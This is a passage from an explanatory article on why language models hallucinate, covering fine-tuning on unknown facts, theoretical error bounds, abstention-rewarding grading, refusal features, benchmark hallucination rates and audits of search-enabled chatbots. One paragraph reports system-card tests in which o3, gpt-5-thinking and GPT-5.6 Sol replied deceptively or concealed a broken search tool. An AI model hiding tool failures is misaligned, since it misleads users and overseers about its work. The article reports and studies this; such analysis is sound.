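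Another reader objected that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the models trained only by imitation hallucinated less than those that also had reinforcement learning. A third replied that this was true only of the largest model. That is a weak defence, since the largest model matters most. A better reply is that the InstructGPT figures covered tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the facts. Goldberg's argument concerns only questions that a model must answer from its weights.

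### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Some readers also doubted that the argument applied when fine-tuning changes the whole network, because the model might then learn the new fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a pre-trained Google model, and questions made from Wikidata facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

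The researchers first sorted the questions by how well the model could already answer them. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four worked examples, and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. Greedy decoding was always right for 24% of the questions and sometimes right for 23%. For another 17%, only sampling produced the right answer. The model never answered the remaining 36% correctly in 170 tries, and the researchers classed those facts as unknown.

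They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, and deleting them barely changed the results. After 50 passes, when the model could reproduce every training answer, the unknown facts did a lot of harm. The table shows test accuracy for models trained on only one kind of fact.

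| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Questions always right before, early stop | Questions always right before, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only when sampled | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

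After 50 passes of fine-tuning on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had always answered correctly before. None of those questions was in the training data.

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a straight-line formula to the results of all their mixed datasets. With $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ for the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model had learned, out of $|D|$ in the dataset, it is

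$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

When the model learned unknown facts making up a further tenth of the dataset, its accuracy fell by about 0.8 points. On seven kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, it fell by about 0.3 points. This second drop is the study's best evidence for the imitation argument, because learning where an obscure place is should not affect a model's answer about who founded a company unless the model has picked up a general habit of guessing.

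The model might also have suffered general damage. The models in these tests always gave an answer, so the researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a habit of inventing answers from ordinary forgetting. Fifty passes is a lot of training, and memorising facts one by one may disturb the weights more than practising facts the model has already learned.

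*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two later studies that support different mechanisms. Kang and others found that fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the manner of the replies they had seen for unfamiliar questions in training, as Goldberg's argument predicts. Sun and others found that learning a new fact made the words of its answer more likely even in irrelevant contexts. A model newly taught that Oasis started at the Boardwalk might then name the Boardwalk for other bands. That error would come from overgeneralising one fact rather than from a habit of guessing.

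The remedy is fairly simple, at least for short questions. Developers can stop fine-tuning early or remove from the fine-tuning data any facts the model does not already know. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta matched Llama 3's instruction-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pre-training. But Gekhman's team tested only one model, and early stopping is harder when the fine-tuning data covers many tasks on which performance peaks at different times.

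### False statements from pre-training alone

Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because pre-trained models also fail to admit ignorance. Chen and colleagues, who built the small Classical Chinese model, tested eight pre-trained models in three languages, and none expressed more doubt about invented material than about real material. Their own model used phrases of doubt in 8.3% of its replies to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones. These figures come from seven stages of a single training run, so the gap is only suggestive, but the conclusion that pre-trained models fail to admit ignorance doesn't depend on it. The model seems to have learned such phrases as a form of politeness, because in the old histories it trained on, an official often says "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer.

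Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of the four from OpenAI, give a mathematical reason to expect pre-trained models to make false statements in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that a model that could produce only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, so wherever telling them apart is hard, producing only true ones must be hard too.

Take a set of plausible statements, some valid ($\mathcal{V}$) and some errors ($\mathcal{E}$), and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that it gives to errors. Now use the model as a judge. Show it a mixture, half drawn from the training text's valid statements and half picked at random from the errors, and count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$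 is the share of statements that the judge gets wrong, then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The proof considers the two mistakes the judge can make. If the judge accepts an error, the model has given that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it will sometimes state it. The judge rejects a valid statement when the model gives it too little probability. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability missing from rejected statements goes to other statements, mostly errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up only half of the judge's test.

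The term $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training text. Pre-training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if it were large, simply scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the training penalty.

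Birthdays are a convenient example because they follow no pattern. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge misjudges 20% of statements and $\delta$ is zero, the model's error rate is at least 39%.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error rate from how often the facts appear in the training text. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next mention is of somebody new is about 20%. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so if it gives a date, it will almost certainly be wrong. Its error rate should therefore be at least about 20%. The errors needn't concern the people mentioned once, whose share of the mentions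 is used only to estimate how often new people come up.

With $N$ training examples and a share $u$ that appear exactly once, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; u - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions. The corrections matter for small amounts of text. With a million examples and a share of 20%, the bound guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million it guarantees about 18%.

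Chatbots need not hallucinate, because the bound applies to models that match the statistics of their training text, and dialogue training can break that match. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, because people rarely write "I don't know" after a question about a birthday. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning.

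The bound from facts seen once is also of limited use for well-documented facts. The leading models in Calderon and colleagues' test had stored nearly all such facts and erred mainly by failing to recall them. The general inequality still covers those errors, since a model that can't recall a fact will also judge statements about it badly, but it doesn't explain why recall fails. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that errors have other causes. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which thinks before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

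*Innovation* (2026) raises a question about how hallucination is defined. The 2024 framework has no notion of truth apart from the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Kalai and colleagues' newer version of the framework largely avoids this problem by treating validity as separate from the text, but it assumes that the text has no errors. They reply that the many errors in real text should raise the error rate further. This seems right, because a model can copy a false statement as easily as a true one.

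### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Dialogue training could in principle stop models from guessing. Kalai and colleagues think guessing persists because developers compare their models on tests that give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30% confident that Oasis first played at the Haçienda. If it answers "the Haçienda", its expected score is 0.3. If it answers "I don't know", it scores 0. Guessing raises the expected score whenever confidence is above zero, so a model that always guesses will tend to rank higher than one that has the same knowledge but sometimes says it doesn't know.

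They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence that the test requires. A model with confidence $p$ then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. These are the expected scores for two levels of confidence:

| Required confidence | Points lost for an error | Guess at 30% confidence | Guess at 80% confidence |
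|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2 points, but by its own formula it is 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a required confidence of 67%.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school exams use. Kalai and colleagues add that a test's instructions should state how confident a model must be to answer, and that the best-known tests should adopt this rule. They argue that a separate test for hallucination won't help much if all the others reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score that answer below a passable reply that contains a hallucination.

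The calculation is correct, but it is less certain that it explains what chatbots do, because the paper includes no experiment in which changing the grading changed a model's behaviour. The argument assumes that developers train or select models for high test scores, which they surely do to some extent. But before Epoch AI told models to treat its test as a guessing game, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions. Its developer evidently accepted a low score to reduce errors, so leaderboards don't force developers to build models that guess.

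Human raters, like the tests, may encourage models to guess. Chen and colleagues cite 2024 research that found the preference data used to train chatbots is biased against hedged replies. If so, reinforcement learning from human feedback would favour the confident wrong answer about the Haçienda.

This complicates the remedy that Schulman and Goldberg proposed. Reinforcement learning discourages guessing only if a wrong answer scores lower than no answer. Goldberg had already suggested high scores for correct answers, fairly low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors, and warned that the balance would be hard to get right. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded only correct answers when they trained models for better recall, so the models had no incentive to abstain.

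### Signals for familiar names

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign of whether it has the answer. Chen and colleagues found a rudimentary sign of this in pre-trained models by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Their Classical Chinese model's perplexity was 2.4 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. The ratio was 4.2 for real people in false situations, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination in 1057 and then presenting the art of flying. Among four English GPT-2 models, the ratio for invented events rose with model size, from 1.7 to 2.5.

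This signal partly reflects familiar wording. The phrase for the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi appears 40 times in the Classical Chinese training text, which never mentions the invented campaign against the Arab Empire. Familiar wording is often, but not always, a reasonable sign of knowledge.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found more specific signals in Google's Gemma 2. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one kind of thing. Some features responded to the names of athletes, films, songs and cities that the model knew, and others to names it didn't know. Strengthening these features could make the dialogue model decline questions about people it knew, or invent details about people it didn't. The researchers had found the features in the pre-trained model, so dialogue training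 apparently used a signal that was already there.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes how such a signal affects refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default when a user asks it a question, but a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says that it can't tell when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, because nothing has suppressed the features that lead it to decline.

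The mechanism fails when a model recognises a name but hasn't stored the fact requested. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Recognising his name suppressed the refusal, so the model had to produce a title. The same could easily happen with a question about where Oasis played their first gig, because almost any model will recognise the band, whether or not it has stored the answer.

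The evidence for this account is good but narrow. When the researchers changed the features, the model's answers changed, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But they looked at only a few examples in one model, and said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The account also can't explain all guessing, since models sometimes invent facts about people nobody has heard of.

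### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from the firm Artificial Analysis that measures knowledge and guessing separately. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1, which drops the questions that had become too easy. This version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

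The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstaining neither adds nor subtracts points. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

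When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Grok 4 answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus, but Claude came first because it guessed less.

Scores have risen a great deal since. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. That is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. It therefore still guesses wrongly more often than it declines to answer, and it makes few errors mainly because it answers so many questions correctly.

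Artificial Analysis published hallucination rates for several other leading models in the fall of 2026. Effort is the setting that controls how much thinking a model does.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The two hallucination rates reported for Gemini 4 Carbon have caused some confusion. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives the lower one without mentioning the effort setting. It matches the 4% that Artificial Analysis lists for medium effort, while the 11% figure applies to high effort. Perhaps the model produces more candidate answers when it thinks longer, and then gives some that it should have withheld.

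Voss also overstates how often the model hallucinates, putting it at 4.2% of factual questions. That rate excludes the questions the model answered correctly. Voss reports that Carbon got at least 45% right, so it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all the questions.

A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question. The rate also seems to depend more on training than on ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Those figures predate version 1.1, so they aren't strictly comparable with the ones in the table.

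Some developers might have tuned their models to the published questions. To check, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The scores differed by only 0.2 points on average.

The firm's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, now rewards abstaining. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the share on which it avoids a wrong guess (one minus the hallucination rate) counts for another 5%. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and is 30% confident about each of the rest. If it abstains on all 40, it earns 6 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding wrong guesses, for a total of 11. If it guesses every time, it gets 12 more right and 28 wrong, and earns only 7.2 points, all for accuracy. Kalai and colleagues asked for something close to this, an incentive to abstain within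 a ranking that developers care about, though the other parts of the index may still reward guessing.

### Training a model to hold back

The simplest way to train for abstention is to put it in the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues took their dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model with the ordinary answers attempted everything and got 43.0% right. As shares of all the questions, the results look like this:

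| Labels for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The model's share of correct answers fell by 6.7 points and its share of wrong answers fell by 34.6 points, so it avoided about five errors for each correct answer lost. That is worthwhile for most uses. Long training also did much less harm with the new labels. After 50 passes, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted was still 61.8%, though it attempted slightly fewer. But developers must find out in advance which facts the model lacks, which in this study took more than 15 million model answers.

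Reinforcement learning avoids that step, if the reward treats abstaining differently from being wrong. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The effect is easy to see with the formula that Yang and colleagues used to compare five answers to the same question. Suppose a model produces one right answer, one "I don't know" and three wrong answers. These are the adjustments under each reward:

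| Reply | Right-or-wrong reward | Adjustment | Three-way reward | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | +2 | 1 | +1.75 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer, while training with the three-way reward encourages it, though less than the right answer. The difference is greatest when the model lacks the fact. If a group has one "I don't know" and four wrong answers, the right-or-wrong reward is the same for all five and the model learns nothing, while the three-way reward gives the "I don't know" +2. *TruthRL* reports that its method reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

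This kind of reward can also make a model too cautious. Its threshold is fixed at 50%, so a model that is 45% confident about the Boardwalk should abstain, even though some users would rather have the name. In practice, a model can withhold many more answers than this. One model in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* learned to decline nearly everything.

Instead of withholding an answer, a model can give it along with a level of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $q$ is the confidence that the model states, the reward is

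$$y - (q - y)^2.$$

A model that is right 30% of the time has an expected reward of 0.09 if it states 30% confidence, and −0.4 if it claims to be certain. Stating the true probability always gives the highest expected reward. When the stated confidence equals the true probability $p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that training with this reward made the stated confidence much more accurate without lowering the accuracy of the answers.

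If a model gives its confidence in each answer as a number, it doesn't have to withhold any answers, and users can set their own threshold for trusting them. But users have to interpret the number, and Kalai and colleagues point out that replies such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" would be unnatural in conversation. Ordinary phrases may work well enough. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with 404 participants, who agreed with an AI system less often and did their task more accurately when its replies included "I'm not sure, but...". The more impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

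## Web search and the error rates of chatbots in use

Most of the experiments described so far excluded web search to test what the model had stored in its weights. But ChatGPT can browse the web by default, so the errors its users see depend on the search as well as on the model. Search can supply facts that a model never stored or fails to recall, so the model need not guess or decline to answer. Search can also mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly.

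### From a question to a searched answer

Suppose a user who has been talking about Oasis asks, "And where did they play first?" That question makes a poor search query because it doesn't name the band, so the language model first writes one that makes sense alone, such as "Oasis first gig venue". The search component returns a list of pages, and the software around the model fetches some of them and adds the most relevant passages to the conversation. The model then writes its reply one token at a time as usual, but the text it continues now includes those passages. If one of them mentions that Oasis made their debut at the Boardwalk, "Boardwalk" becomes a likely next word even if the model never stored the fact. A current chatbot may repeat this cycle several times, with a new query whenever the results don't contain the answer.

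Shuster and colleagues at Facebook made an influential early case for this approach in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021). In one design they used, the search component gives each passage $z$ a weight $p(z \mid x)$ for how well it matches the conversation $x$. The model predicts the next token $y_i$ separately with each passage, and the system averages the predictions:

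$$p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the reply so far. Say that a passage about the first gig has a weight of 0.7 and makes "Boardwalk" 90% likely, while a passage about the band's haircuts has a weight of 0.3 and makes it 10% likely. The average is 66%. With the weights swapped it is only 34%, so a bad ranking can waste a good passage.

Human judges found far fewer hallucinations in the replies of models that searched than in those of models that relied on their weights. But the models searched Wikipedia and the conversations were about subjects it covers, so a suitable passage usually existed, which isn't guaranteed when a chatbot searches the open web.

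A year later, Google's LaMDA also learned when to search. It drafted a reply, then either sent a query to a set of tools (a search system, a calculator and a translator) or passed the reply to the user. Thoppilan and colleagues reported in *LaMDA* (2022) that this training improved groundedness. This measure is, among replies with factual claims, the share whose claims known sources supported, which is closer to faithfulness than to correctness.

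### Where a search goes wrong

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit in which researchers gave six chatbots 25 multiple-choice questions a day from each of six regional BBC News services for two weeks. The questions covered details from that day's stories, such as exact figures and named sources, which the models could seldom have learned in training. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 (11.9%) were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% right.

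Three language models sorted the wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot hadn't found a relevant enough page. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same subject with different facts. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always answered correctly.

A simple formula shows why finding the page matters so much. Let $f$ be the chance that the search finds the right page, $r$ the chance of a correct answer with that page, and $m$ the chance of a correct answer without it. Then

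$$\text{accuracy} = f r + (1-f)\,m.$$

With invented values of 0.9, 0.98 and 0.3, accuracy is 91.2%. Perfect reading would add less than two percentage points, while perfect search would add nearly seven. The value of $m$ can also be lower than the model's closed-book accuracy, because an unhelpful page may displace a correct answer the model would have given from memory, as happened with PanGu-α.

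The audit's results in Hindi look like a search failure of this kind. Average accuracy was 79.3% for the Hindi service and 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five. The models read Hindi fluently, but the site they cited most for Hindi questions was the English Wikipedia. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse.

The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened to sue AI companies that copy it anyway. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Stanford HAI suggests that the companies differ in how far they comply with publishers' restrictions, as well as in how well their products search. If so, a chatbot can score lower in this audit because its developer complies.

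Chatbots that search the web also answer less accurately when the user's question contains a mistake. Over four days, the researchers added one false detail to each question from the US and Canada service, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions. With the false details, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Noticing the mistake did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59%, but its searches often found the true facts anyway.

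Occasionally the search tool doesn't work, and the chatbot's reply may not mention it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test with broken browsing tools. OpenAI's o3 replied deceptively 61% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that thinks before it answers, did so 11% of the time. In a similar test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both were at maximum effort. OpenAI ran that test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage this.

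Chatbots still make many errors in demanding tests such as HalluHard even when web search works, perhaps partly because they state more details after reading pages full of names and dates, and can get any of those details wrong.

### When a page contradicts the model's memory

A web page may give a different answer from the one a model learned in training. One question in the BBC audit was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave the widely quoted range of 10–12%, and answered 10%. The model may well have seen that range in training too, in which case what it had learned matched the site but not the BBC's report.

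Sometimes a web search finds a correct page but what the model learned in training is out of date. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found chatbots presenting superseded policies and figures as current. If a model learned an old benefit rate from years of web pages, a single page with the new rate has to override a strong association.

In other cases the web page is wrong. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. But it added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Chatbots did better when NPR and the rating company NewsGuard tested them on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*,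 reports that they mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

Developers could settle these conflicts in advance by training a model to answer only from the retrieved text, not from memory. Retrieved pages can reflect facts that changed after training ended, and users can check them, which they can't do with a model's weights. This approach would also remove the invented details that models add from memory to otherwise well-sourced replies.

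The main objection to suppressing recall is that memory is one of the few defences against errors on web pages. If a fan site says that Oasis first played at King Tut's, a model that had stored the correct venue, the Boardwalk, could notice the disagreement and search again. A model with suppressed recall would repeat the error, and could not answer from memory when a search failed. It might also write worse queries, because a rough idea of the answer helps in searching for it.

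Training a chatbot to suppress recall makes most sense when it answers from a company's own checked documents. The objection seems stronger on the open web. Such training would also make accuracy almost independent of carry-over, since a chatbot could name the Boardwalk correctly every time without using anything it learned about the gig in pre-training.

### OpenAI's error rates for ChatGPT

The GPT-5 card includes error rates for something close to normal use. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse. A language model with web access then picked out the factual claims in the replies and checked them. These are the results that OpenAI published in August 2025, where gpt-5-main is the faster version of GPT-5:

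| Model | Claims with a major or minor error | Replies with at least one major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first column includes minor errors, while the second counts only replies with major ones. By these figures, gpt-5-thinking made about one wrong claim in every three replies, but fewer than one reply in twenty had a major error. So most of its errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few replies.

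The last column helps to show whether a model became more accurate by saying less. Saying less can't explain much of gpt-5-thinking's improvement, since it made almost as many correct claims as o3. The case of gpt-5-main is less clear, because it made about 1.3 fewer claims per reply, correct or not, than GPT-4o. If 30% of the claims it left out would have been wrong, brevity alone would account for the whole improvement.

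OpenAI checked the automatic judge against people, who agreed with it on 75% of claims. The claims in this check probably included more errors than usual, which makes the disagreement less worrying next to an error rate of 4.5%. For the judge and the people to disagree on a quarter of the claims, at least one side must have rejected an eighth or more of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the automatic judge tended to be right about errors that people had missed. This is plausible, though OpenAI was reviewing its own judge.

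In the same card's results without search, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. GPT-5's score of 95.1% with search suggests that searching removes most of these errors, but this is close to a best case because every SimpleQA question has a short answer that its writers found online.

Search doesn't account for all of GPT-5's improvement over o3. On prompts from LongFact and FActScore, which ask for long replies, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without browsing. OpenAI used o3 as the judge, so any bias toward its own replies would have made the gap look smaller.

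OpenAI tested its 2026 models on harder prompts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors on these than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error. In September, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially at settings that allow little thinking.

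Selecting conversations this way favours new models somewhat. Errors are partly random, so some of the flagged ones would disappear if the same model answered again. The selection also leaves out errors that users didn't notice. Someone who asks where Oasis first played probably doesn't know, and so is unlikely to flag a wrong answer such as the Haçienda.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) adds two sets of prompts: conversations with a lot of factual content, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the August version of Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. The smaller Luna, which became the default for free users, cut them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, on financial, medical and legal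 prompts, replies with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna.

These are relative reductions, so a 68% cut could take the share of faulty replies from 50% to 16% or from 5% to 1.6%, a difference that would matter to a patient or an investor. OpenAI also warns that the prompts are deliberately difficult, so error rates on them don't describe average use and aren't comparable with the 4.5% from 2025.

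OpenAI also tried to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol rewrite the last reply, and searched the results for misbehaviour. It predicted that Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5, and described the rate of fabricated facts as very low, though it acknowledged that its judge for that category was imprecise. The method detects misbehaviour from the model's thinking, so it probably misses honest mistakes, such as recalling the wrong Manchester club, because the thinking would show no sign of deceit.

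Comparing companies is even harder. The blogger thezvi complained in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, and that changes of method often rule out comparisons with earlier results. Google DeepMind's latest test does include rivals' models. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the test measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and that another company's model leads with 92.4%. This standard is strict, since a model with a 99% chance of answering each easy question correctly would get only about 90% of them right ten times in a row.

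### What outside audits found

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest audit of chatbots' news answers. Journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and assessed the replies. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 45% of more than 3,000 replies had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of replies, while 20% had factual inaccuracies and 14% lacked context. More than half of the faulty replies therefore had no significant factual error, although the article's title describes the problems as ones of accuracy.

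An earlier BBC study, from December 2024, found significant problems in 51% of replies. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that 45 BBC journalists judged the same four chatbots on 100 news questions. The fall from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of progress, because the later study added many more countries, languages and judges.

Full Fact wanted to test chatbots when reliable information was scarcest, so from February 2026 its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each false claim just before publishing a fact check of it. They asked again afterwards. Full Fact lists 39 major errors from the first five months, many of them made by more than one model. It doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate.

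Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern pictures or videos. For example, several models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. Such errors are weak evidence about whether a chatbot can state facts from its training text. The second round of questions is more relevant to search. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected themselves once a fact check was online, but two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani and then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

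Full Fact's autumn report covers more ordinary questions. For ten weeks its team asked leading models the same questions every day, then marked the replies to 22 of them, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were apparently Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which are named in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims on the sensitive subjects. Common faults included giving outdated information and presenting the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all four nations.

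In *Can you trust AI?*, the consumer group Which? found similar faults in chatbots' advice about money and travel. Perplexity scored highest, ChatGPT second lowest and Meta AI lowest. The errors included the wrong annual allowance for ISAs (tax-free savings accounts). ChatGPT told Which? that travel insurance is compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. It is required only for travellers who need a visa, which UK residents don't.

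### Why developers and auditors report different rates

OpenAI's 4.5% and the broadcasters' 45% seem to describe different technologies. Much of the gap comes from what they count:

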